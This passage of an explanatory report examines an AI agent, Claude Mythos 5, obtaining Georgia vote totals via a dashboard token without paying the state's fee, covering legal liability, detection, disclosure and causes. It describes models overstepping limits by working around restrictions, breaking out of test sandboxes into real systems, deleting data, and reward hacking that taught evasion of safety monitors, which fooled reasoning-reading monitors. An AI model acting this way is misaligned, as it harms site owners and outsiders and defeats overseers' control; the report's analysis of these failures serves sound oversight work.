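They do have to follow the Eleventh Circuit on federal law, and its main decision on automated collection, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), is less favorable to the practice. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance prices, but let anyone look up quotes for free on a public website. A hacker working for its competitors ran a program that requested quotes for every combination of personal details in two zip codes, collecting more than 43 million in four days. The court said that Compulife had given the public permission to take as many quotes as a human could, but that a robot can collect far more. It held that collecting quotes this way could be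 an improper way of acquiring a trade secret, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that it was.

However, *Compulife* concerned trade secrets, not the federal hacking law. Compulife also lost a claim under Florida's anti-hacking statute because the public site had no technical barrier. Georgia would struggle to call its voter totals a trade secret because it sells the underlying list to anyone who orders it. Under the ruling, permission for people to look things up doesn't always extend to a program that takes everything, and that idea could matter here. How far it applies to Claude depends on how many queries Claude made, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

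An older case resembles the Georgia facts more closely. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a partner found that an AT&T server would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right identification number. They used a program to guess numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. It did not decide whether the access was a crime, although the judges said prosecutors had shown no breach of a password or other technical barrier.

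Kayyem's claim is not absurd, because prosecutors have charged a human for collecting data that was freely available from a server. But that prosecution came before *Van Buren*, involved private information, and failed.

### Georgia's own computer-crime law

The Georgia Computer Systems Protection Act is stricter than the federal law in some ways and looser in others. The relevant offense is computer theft, which carries up to 15 years in prison. A person commits it by using a computer while knowing that the use is "without authority" and intending to take someone else's property. Property includes data, and copying it can be enough because the offense doesn't require intent to deprive the owner of it. Use without authority includes any use that exceeds the owner's permission. *Van Buren* interprets only the federal Act, so a Georgia court could give the state's rules about payment more weight.

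The same law also covers computer trespass and computer invasion of privacy, but neither fits a request for vote totals. Trespass requires an intention to delete, obstruct or alter something, and invasion of privacy concerns personal data about another person.

The Georgia law doesn't make unauthorized access a crime by itself, and the state's politicians have argued about that gap before, in another case involving election data. In 2016 the security researcher Logan Lamb discovered that a Kennesaw State University server used for Georgia's elections let anyone download records on millions of voters. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors charged nobody. Legislators then passed SB 315, which would have made unauthorized access a crime even without theft or damage, but Governor Nathan Deal vetoed it in 2018.

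### Two versions of the facts

If the website gave a token to every visitor, as the Guardian said an old version did, according to Bot Mutiny, then it had no gate under the reasoning in *hiQ*. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that websites are open by default and that trespass begins when someone bypasses a check on who the visitor is. A token given to every visitor is not such a check. The old online instructions that EconoTimes mentions would also help Anthropic if the agency wrote them, because an owner who publishes directions for getting in has little basis to object when someone follows them.

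A prosecutor could reply that the token gave visitors permission only to load the charts on the page, so any query beyond those charts reached an area that was off limits. That argument would be hard to win if nothing on the server separated the free figures from the paid ones.

The case looks worse for Anthropic if the token was proof of payment, because a state that issues tokens only to paying customers has closed access to everyone else. If Claude had faked a payment or used a customer's token, a court would probably find the access unauthorized, but nobody has accused it of either. The case is harder to decide if the site should have checked for payment but issued the token anyway. Access was then open by mistake if only technical barriers count, but closed if the owner's rules count as well, and *Van Buren* doesn't settle which view is right. The idea that the token was proof of payment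 also fits poorly with Georgia's current price list, which includes no paid access to a dashboard.

Even then, the state would find it hard to sue under the federal Act, because most civil claims require at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The missed fee was only $485, and it probably doesn't count, because the Act covers lost revenue only when it results from an interruption of service. The cost of investigating an intrusion does count. In *Ryanair v. Booking*, a jury found in 2024 that the travel company Booking had violated the Act, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved $5,000 in losses. Georgia's law has no such minimum, so a claim under it would be easier to bring, if the state could prove the required knowledge and intention.

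A court would want to know whether the server checked for payment, whether any page Claude opened mentioned a fee, and what Claude wrote in its reasoning when it requested the token. Georgia can check the first point in its own code and logs, but the reasoning is in Anthropic's transcript. The law firm Lowenstein similarly pointed out that in the cybersecurity-test break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. Anthropic can keep the Georgia transcript private unless a lawsuit or criminal inquiry forces the company to hand it over.

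### Who would be responsible?

The hardest part of a criminal case would be finding a human with the required state of mind, and Kayyem avoids that problem by adding the condition "if done by a human". Federal prosecutors must prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally, and Georgia prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the use was without authority. Claude can't be the defendant because it is neither a person nor an organization, so its transcript wouldn't be enough, however clearly it showed that Claude had noticed the fee and decided to avoid it.

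The researcher is the obvious person to hold criminally responsible, but by Anthropic's account the researcher asked only for public data, and so intended something lawful. This differs from the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-spreading program that crashed thousands of computers. Morris hadn't meant to cause that much damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission. A person can therefore be guilty even if their software goes further than they expected, but only if they intended some unauthorized access.

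The researcher's position would be weaker if they had seen the token request, understood that it avoided a fee and let Claude continue, or if they had told Claude to get the data by any means available. Nothing public suggests that either happened.

Under federal law, Anthropic could be criminally liable as a company, but normally only for crimes that its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If no employee had the required intent, an act that would be a crime for a human might not be a crime when an agent does it unasked. A court could try to hold the company liable anyway by treating the model's reasoning as the company's own knowledge. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of legal principles that judges often consult, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

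Civil liability is easier to establish, because many claims require only carelessness. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 California, where Anthropic is based, passed AB 316, which stops companies from arguing as a defense in civil cases that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, and there may be little harm to prove because the list price was $485.

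The most relevant court order on AI agents so far came in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon using a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the order later that month.

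If other courts adopt Chesney's reasoning, a company that sends an agent to a website will need the website owner's permission, whatever its user wants. But her order is a weak guide to the Georgia case. Comet entered password-protected accounts, and Amazon had already told Perplexity to stop. No published account reports that Georgia had given Anthropic such a warning. Perplexity also built its agent to shop on sites like Amazon, so its access was deliberate.

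If this happened again, Anthropic would have more trouble claiming it didn't know that its models sometimes get around tokens and fees, because its October 9 report describes Claude doing so. That knowledge would support a claim of carelessness if Anthropic ran agents without adequate safeguards. It would probably not be enough for a criminal conviction, because knowing that a model might misbehave is different from intending it to enter a particular computer without permission.

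## How was the access detected, and who was told when?

Anthropic told Georgia about the access on October 8, 2026, and the public learned of it 17 days later. The company seems to have discovered the access by searching stored transcripts, not by detecting it as it happened. Anthropic began those searches in July because of an incident at OpenAI.

### How the searches began and grew

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether Claude had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been offline. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review started on July 23, and staff halted all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July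 24 they had found three break-ins among 141,006 evaluation runs. They contacted the affected organizations on July 27, and the two they reached had not noticed the break-ins.

The first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's September 9 report, staff wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents search the records for whatever looks relevant. Staff came across the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

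Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and subagents, to which an agent delegates parts of a task. An automated scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe.

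Finding known cases again is a useful check on a search, but there were only four, all from one partner's tests, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably the search would catch a different kind of misbehavior. A token request on a state website was also far milder than what Anthropic was looking for at that stage.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. It also notes that legal duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A company that never searches its records therefore has little to report, and Anthropic deserves some credit for looking.

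Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic in August. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which models, dates and types of evaluation were covered by the 141,006 runs it had searched, or whether the three break-ins were the only ones. The discovery of a fourth break-in showed that there had been more.

### Which search found the Georgia case?

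Anthropic's spokespeople have not said how the company found the Georgia case. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the October 9 report attributes most of its cases to the review that began in July. Staff extended that review to tests that give Claude internet access on purpose. They looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins, found none, and then looked for milder ones.

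"Most" allows for exceptions, and the Georgia case may well be one. The review focused on tests, but the researcher was using Claude for work. Anthropic's list of what was in the 481 million transcripts did not mention its employees' own use of Claude, although it ended with "and more". Rijo reports that the company was still scanning internal use on October 9. The most likely explanation is that the Georgia case was an early result of that scan. The researcher may also have noticed the token request and reported it.

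A live monitor is the least likely explanation. Nothing blocked Claude from getting the data, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Curi and Isenstadt that the company added measures against such actions afterwards. The dates also make it doubtful that a monitor raised an alert without blocking anything. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints in full an October 9 statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. According to the task force, Anthropic discovered several incidents involving "government and other systems" in late September, and all of them "occurred in the past". The statement doesn't list the incidents, but Georgia's was probably among them, because Anthropic said it had briefed the White House on its cases involving government agencies.

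If the model was Mythos 5 and the researcher used it after its June release, the access went unnoticed for a few days to nearly four months.

### Why nobody caught it at the time

Anthropic conceded in July that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have exposed the break-ins sooner. Better monitoring might also have caught the Georgia case, but that case is harder to detect. When a test should have no internet connection, a simple scan for real web addresses can find suspect transcripts. A project that collects public data from websites produces web addresses throughout, so the same scan would flag nearly every session, and a reviewer would have to judge whether Claude had overstepped in each one.

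That judgment can depend on a detail that is easy to miss. Suppose an agent requests tokens for two dashboards, one with free data and one with data the owner sells. The requests may look identical in the transcript. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to know about the fee, which the owner may mention only on a page the agent never opened.

Reviewers can also trust the model's explanation too readily. Anthropic found in tests that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying break-in, because they accepted Claude's reasoning that the target was simulated. If Claude wrote that requesting a token from Georgia's website was routine, a monitor might have accepted that too.

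For these reasons, Anthropic may have found only some of the cases that occurred. Nobody outside the company can estimate what proportion it found. Rijo points out that the October 9 report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

The state doesn't seem to have noticed the access either, since its account begins with Anthropic contacting it. This isn't surprising, because a token request followed by some queries looks much like an ordinary visit, and the organizations that Anthropic reached in July had failed to notice far more intrusive activity. A website's owner will probably learn of this kind of misuse only if the agent's user or developer tells them.

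### Who learned of it, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June or later, if the model was Mythos 5 | Claude obtains the vote counts |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers incidents involving government systems, probably including Georgia's |
| Thursday, October 8 | Anthropic contacts Georgia's secretary of state |
| Friday, October 9 | Anthropic informs the White House task force and publishes its report without naming Georgia. The White House contacts Georgia |
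| Sunday, October 25 | WSB-TV reports the access at 4:12 p.m., Fox Business at 5:32 p.m. and Axios at 6:26 p.m. |
| Monday, October 26 | Georgia's officials deny any breach or paywall bypass. Anthropic gives reporters a second statement |
| Tuesday, November 3 | Midterm elections |

WSB-TV reported the dates when Anthropic and the White House first contacted Georgia, citing the secretary of state's office. The dates are consistent with the task force's statement that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today". The White House therefore alerted Georgia on the same day the task force heard from Anthropic.

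If Anthropic found the Georgia case in late September, it took between one and two and a half weeks to tell the state. That was slower than in July, when it contacted the affected organizations three days after finding the break-ins. The task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it set no deadline.

However, Anthropic had already made mistakes by rushing a disclosure. In its July report, it judged the break-ins to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. That is a good reason to take time over a public explanation, but a weaker reason to delay a private warning. Anthropic could have told Georgia that Claude had taken data from its website and sent the analysis later.

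Two of the other cases in the October 9 report became public immediately, but the Georgia case stayed out of the news for another 16 days. Philadelphia's police department announced on October 9 that it had received a false tip from Claude. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them.

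### Should Anthropic have named Georgia?

One of Anthropic's two reasons for leaving out names was to protect vulnerable systems, which is common practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the owner privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. Georgia had had one day's notice, and naming the state then could have led other people to look for a weakness in its website less than a month before an election.

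The main argument against secrecy is that it left Anthropic as the only judge of its own conduct. Rijo stresses that the company made the product, investigated the incident and wrote the report, and that nobody had independently verified the findings. Events after Georgia was named support this criticism. Within about a day, reporters had obtained the state's denial that Claude had bypassed a paywall, and a cybersecurity professor had inspected the website. The dispute about the fee could not have surfaced while readers knew only that the data belonged to some state agency.

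The second reason is that the organizations asked for anonymity. A public agency may ask for it because it has a flaw to fix or because it wants to avoid embarrassment, and a reader of the report can't tell which. Anthropic has not said whether Georgia was among those that asked. The report does name the Philadelphia police, who had already come forward, and da.gd, a link-shortening service whose operator had contacted Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have let each organization decide whether to be named. That is considerate to the people whose systems Claude misused, but it also gives them control over what the public learns about Claude.

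Anthropic could instead have described the agency as an election office without naming the state, though nothing in the coverage suggests that it did. That description would have given voters the most relevant fact 25 days before the election. But voters might also have suspected every election office in the country, and reporters would have called all fifty states until one confirmed it, so it might not have protected Georgia for long.

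Anthropic's silence was reasonable on October 9. It became harder to defend once Georgia had concluded that its website needed no changes, because disclosure then no longer risked exposing a weakness. We don't know when the office reached that conclusion, but a spokesperson was saying so publicly by October 26.

### Should Georgia have spoken sooner?

Curi and Isenstadt relied on one unnamed source for the claim that federal officials had unsuccessfully urged the secretary of state's office to disclose the incident sooner. Other outlets repeated the claim without adding a second source, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026) credits Axios in the headline.

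The claim is plausible. On October 9 the task force said publicly that it expected Anthropic to show "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", and officials who held that view could easily have pressed Georgia to do the same. But the account makes the White House look good at the expense of Raffensperger, who has a long-running dispute with President Trump. In January 2021 Trump pressed Raffensperger to "find" enough votes to overturn his defeat in Georgia, and Raffensperger refused. More recently, Raffensperger's office declined to give the Justice Department voters' Social Security numbers. The source could still be right, but this history is a reason to look for a second source.

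The White House could also have announced the incident. It had known about Georgia since October 9, and its task force issued a long statement that day without naming the affected organizations. Officials may have thought the state should make the announcement, which was roughly Anthropic's position too.

Raffensperger defended his office by saying it had nothing to announce. He told WSB-TV that "some people" had thought "there's nothing there", because the data was public. The law probably didn't require an announcement. Georgia's breach-notification statute protects personal information, such as a name combined with a Social Security number, and does not cover vote totals. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents mostly by injury, death or catastrophic risk.

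Georgia's officials also had reason to fear that an announcement would mislead people. In November 2018, Brian Kemp was both secretary of state and a candidate for governor. Two days before the election, his office accused Georgia's Democratic Party of trying to hack the voter registration system. State investigators later found no evidence for the accusation. Voters who heard in October 2026 that an AI model had "accessed" election data might have imagined something as serious as that alleged hack, however carefully the state phrased the announcement.

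Still, an early notice would probably have served the state better. The state could have explained on October 9 what Claude had and had not reached, and reporters would have had more than three weeks to check the details before the election. Instead, most readers learned of the incident from headlines about a bypassed paywall nine days before the election, when Georgians were already voting early. The state spent the next day contradicting those headlines. Philadelphia's police gave their account on the day Anthropic published its report, although theirs was more awkward because the false tip concerned a homicide.

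### Reactions before the election

Governor Kemp, who had run Georgia's elections for eight years as secretary of state, took questions on Monday, October 26. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* (2026) reports that he expressed strong confidence in the vote and emphasized that the state's voting equipment stays completely offline. His remarks addressed what voters might fear after seeing only the headlines, but not what Claude had done, since nobody had claimed that it had any contact with a voting machine.

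Raffensperger also spoke mainly about confidence. 95.5 WSB's *Georgia election officials confirm AI bot accessed public voting data* (2026) reported that his office remained focused on making sure Georgians could trust the results. On Tuesday, 95.5 WSB's *Gov. Kemp reassures Georgia voters after AI bot accesses public election data* (2026) reported that state officials were continuing to monitor cybersecurity concerns while assuring voters that their personal information was secure. This monitoring is compatible with the office's view that its public website needed no changes, because a state can watch for new threats without having found a fault.

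The strongest reaction in Washington had come more than two weeks earlier and concerned Anthropic's cases as a group. The task force's leaders, who include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the administration's AI czar, said in a statement that notifying victims and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues noted that the administration's approach to AI had until then been voluntary, at least in name, and that the statement did not explain how the government would penalize a company that failed to comply. The task force also described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent", though "fraudulent" fits false police tips and visa applications much better than a request for vote totals.

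After the Georgia case became public, some of the criticism shifted from the company to the state. Curi and Isenstadt concluded, "Now it's Georgia's turn," after recalling that the administration had faulted Anthropic for inadequate disclosure.

Wickert and Groves cited a new Atlanta Journal-Constitution survey in which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in Georgia supported greater regulation of AI. The respondents almost certainly answered before they heard about Claude's access to the vote counts.

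## Why did Claude go ahead instead of stopping to ask?

In the October 9 report, Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026). Anthropic added that its view "may change with further analysis".

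Anthropic's description of the statistics project fits this account. After getting a token from a state agency's dashboard, Claude Mythos 5 ran its queries "without paying the fee", as Bot Mutiny quotes the report. If the agency was Georgia's, Anthropic does connect the fee with the data Claude took, as EconoTimes' paraphrase suggested, but it would still be unclear whether Claude knew about the fee.

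"Persistence" describes the behavior but doesn't explain it, and users usually want it. An agent setting up software may run into dozens of errors in an hour, and its user expects it to try another way each time. But a deliberate barrier can look much like an error. A server may refuse a request with the same short message whether the address contains a typo or the visitor hasn't paid. A careful agent would consider whether the refusal was deliberate before trying again. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training make its models less likely to do so.

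### How training can teach the wrong habit

Agents get much of their training through reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a practice task, called an environment, and has it try many times. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to score well without doing the task as the developer intended.

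Suppose a practice task asks for the number of library loans in each of 50 towns. The scoring program gives one point for a complete, correct table and zero otherwise. The developer believes all 50 figures are free, but four towns charge for theirs.

In nine of ten attempts, the model fills in 46 rows and then reports that the rest cost money, or asks whether it has a budget. Nobody is there to answer, so the attempt ends with an incomplete table and scores zero. In the tenth, it happens to find a forgotten web page that provides the four missing figures, and it earns the point.

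Training now favors the detour, even though the developer never told the model to ignore fees. The model starts out taking the detour in 10% of its attempts, which is odds of 1 to 9. If each round of training doubles those odds, they reach 128 to 9 after seven rounds, and the model takes the detour in 93% of its attempts. Real training is messier than this, but the direction is the same.

Partial credit wouldn't solve the problem. If 46 correct rows earned 0.92 points, the detour would still earn more, and the model would learn it more slowly. The developer has to score an honest report of the gap higher than a table completed by a detour. That is difficult because the finished table looks the same whether the model paid for the last four figures or got around the fee. The scoring program would have to examine how the model obtained them. If it checks only that every row contains a number,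 the model can learn to make the numbers up.

Nobody was scoring Claude on the statistics project, so reward hacking matters to the Georgia case only if habits learned in training carry over into ordinary work. In its August 31 post on alignment and security, Anthropic described one habit that spread from task to task. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, a habit it had learned in environments that did have a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits.

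### What Anthropic's experiment found

The same post reports an experiment on how reward hacking affects a model. Anthropic trained a model comparable to Claude Opus, one of its larger lines, on 80 of its own flawed environments. Models had cheated in some of these during real training, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating. The company then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on real incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Another language model simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

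The model tried hard to score well and was willing to do harm in the process. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring, give advice on building bioweapons because a grader wanted it, and keep trying to evade safety monitoring to cheat.

Anthropic reran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model as it was before the extra training and on several public Claude models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the training on flawed environments. It is good evidence that reward hacking can make a model more willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

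This experiment is weaker evidence about Georgia. The model was trained only on 80 hackable environments, whereas such environments would make up a far smaller share of a normal training run, and the post doesn't report how often each kind of misbehavior occurred. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Mythos 5 was among the models it compared. If it was, the result counts somewhat against reward hacking as the explanation, since the released models did much better than the experimental one.

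But normal training does contain flawed environments. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and configuration mistakes. It allowed those back into training only after they were fixed. Some flaws still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic hypothesizes that such flaws were "at least partially" related to the summer's break-ins.

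Anthropic's later work gives a reason to doubt that reward hacking explains everything. For the September 9 report, Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and found no single cause. The tendency appeared in some training sessions but did not grow as training went on, which suggests that the training environments weren't directly rewarding it. That search concerned faulty reasoning, not persistence, and Anthropic has published no comparable search for the cause of the Georgia case.

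### The other cases in the October 9 report

The university case clearly shows persistence. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and couldn't reach a university-hosted tool. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. As in Georgia, Claude had a legitimate goal, but running commands on someone else's server is much harder to mistake for an ordinary visit than requesting a token is.

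The false police tip had a different cause, because nothing was blocking the model. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a message claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, though the page gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The company thinks Claude was only producing sample text and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

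Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. For example, a fetch tool might refuse very long addresses, and a shortening service provides a short one that leads to the same page. The harm was slight, but a limit on a tool may be either a technical quirk or a safety measure, and a model that routinely gets around limits may not distinguish between the two.

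A local government's property map is the closest comparison to Georgia, because both cases involved Mythos 5 and a token barrier. Claude took working tokens from the map site's settings file, whereas it got one from the state agency's dashboard by requesting it.

These cases show that Claude models sometimes behave this way, but not how often. Anthropic was searching for misbehavior, so its list would leave out sessions in which Claude encountered a fee and stopped to ask, and there may have been thousands of those.

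### How the break-ins were worse

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 and September 9 happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table summarizes the findings in Anthropic's September report.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
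|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Called its surroundings a simulation almost throughout |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its practice target shut down | Investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Stopped after recognizing a real company |
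| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in the same depth |

Claude did far more harm in these cases, where it stole credentials and destroyed data, than in Georgia, where it read totals that anyone could compute from a $485 list. Anthropic judged the October 9 cases significantly less severe, which is easy to accept for Georgia even on the least favorable reading of the facts.

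The instructions differed just as much. In the exercises, Claude's instructions were to attack something. They included a false statement that it had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits, so Claude had some excuse for mistaking a real company for a simulated one. It had no such excuse in the statistics project, where the researcher had asked only for public data.

A later test shows that the false statement about the internet can't explain all of this behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, this was still a hacking exercise,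 and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

In September Anthropic wrote that the kind of misbehavior seen in the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Georgia case doesn't refute this, because Claude's behavior there was much milder. But that behavior did happen in ordinary use, and it may come from the same tendency to put the task ahead of other people's rules.

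### Did the models know better?

Anthropic's most useful experiments tested how much Mythos 5 understood when it uploaded the malicious package. The company showed each piece of evidence from the session on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the session, the model clearly stated in its written reasoning that it was dealing with a real system for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognize a real system, but it rarely did so once it was committed to a plan.

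Anthropic replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to choose its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but with or without them, it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays. Only an unmistakable statement that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

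In the exercise, Mythos 5 could notice a reason to stop and still carry on, so we can't infer that Claude was unaware of the fee in Georgia just because it went ahead. Nobody has shown that it noticed the fee and continued anyway, and a small fee is a much less dramatic reason to stop than an attack on a real company.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when there was one step in between, and in 40% when there were three. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

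The researcher in the Georgia case presumably asked for public data at the start of the session, and Claude may have requested the token many steps later. If momentum works the same way in harmless tasks, the word "public" may have had little influence by then. This is a guess, because Anthropic measured momentum in models already in the middle of an attack.

In the second experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the session with a short justification and without penalty. The model then quit every time within four steps of discovering that its target had shut down. The original model did not have that option and had looked for another target. Its eventual decision to stop attacking a real company was also partly luck, because when Anthropic replayed the ending, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

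The result suggests that one reason agents don't stop is that nobody has told them they may. New employees often behave the same way until a manager explains that it's fine to come back with half the figures. An Anthropic researcher could have answered a question about a fee in a few seconds, but we don't know whether the instructions invited questions or whether the researcher was at the computer.

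### OpenAI's dashboard case

OpenAI has reported a case that resembles Georgia's more closely than any of the break-ins do. One of its models was supposed to collect public figures from a dashboard but took tables that were not meant for the public. In both cases, the user asked for public information and the model obtained something beyond that request. OpenAI's case looks worse in one respect, because Georgia sells the list behind its totals to anyone who orders it.

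The resemblance makes it harder to blame the Georgia case on something specific to Claude or to one state's website. Other developers have had more serious trouble. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government, and that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test in May. Google says Gemini stopped each time. All three companies train their agents to finish long tasks, so a shared tendency to push past obstacles wouldn't be surprising.

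### Which explanation fits Georgia best?

The most innocent explanation, and the one closest to the state's account, is that nothing blocked Claude's access. Bot Mutiny says the Guardian reported that an old version of the site gave a token to every visitor. If so, Claude had no more reason to ask for permission than it would before opening any web page.

This explanation works only if Claude hadn't seen the fee, and Anthropic's phrase "working around a restriction" makes that somewhat doubtful. Anthropic also told reporters that nobody had asked Claude to request the token, which would be an odd thing to say about a step that every browser performs. But the company had just had to admit that its July report was too generous to its models, so its staff may have preferred to call a borderline case misbehavior rather than risk another correction.

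The vague task only partly explains why Claude went ahead. The request for public data left unclear whether paid data counted, so Claude had to decide or ask. The police tip shows what can go wrong when instructions leave a gap, but all instructions leave gaps, and people usually fill them with common sense. A research assistant who found that some figures cost money would normally mention it. The experiment with reminders also suggests that better wording would have helped, but not reliably, especially if it came only at the start of a long session.

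The remaining explanation is a learned tendency to get around obstacles. The best evidence for it is that Mythos 5 took tokens from the property map's settings file, which is hard to describe as accepting what a website offered. In Anthropic's simulations of the break-ins, Mythos 5 was also more willing than any other model tested to act against systems outside its task. That record makes it more likely than most models to have seen a fee and continued anyway. But a general tendency can't establish what happened in a particular session, because even a model that often gets around barriers also opens many pages that have none.

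On balance, the evidence suggests that Claude had learned a tendency to go ahead without asking, and that a loosely worded request left room for it. The website's openness explains why Claude succeeded, and perhaps why the step looked harmless, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic reported the case as a problem. This conclusion is only moderately secure. It is stronger for the property map and the university server, where Claude plainly got past a barrier. The claim that reward hacking produced the tendency is less secure still, because Anthropic has shown that this can happen but not that it happened here.

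Anthropic could test the explanations without publishing the transcript. It could replay the session from just before the token request, add a line stating that Georgia sells the data, and count how often Claude still requests the token. If Claude usually stopped, the innocent explanation, that it hadn't seen the fee, would be much more plausible. If it usually carried on, seeing the fee probably wouldn't have changed what it did. Anthropic could also run a second set of replays in which the researcher's instructions invited Claude to ask about anything that cost money, to measure how much the original wording contributed to the problem.

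## What did Anthropic change, and would it have prevented this?

Anthropic's best-known change was to switch off live internet access in its internal evaluations. That would not have stopped Claude from taking the Georgia counts, because the researcher was not running an evaluation. Several other changes apply to the staff's everyday use of Claude, and some of them might have caught the token request.

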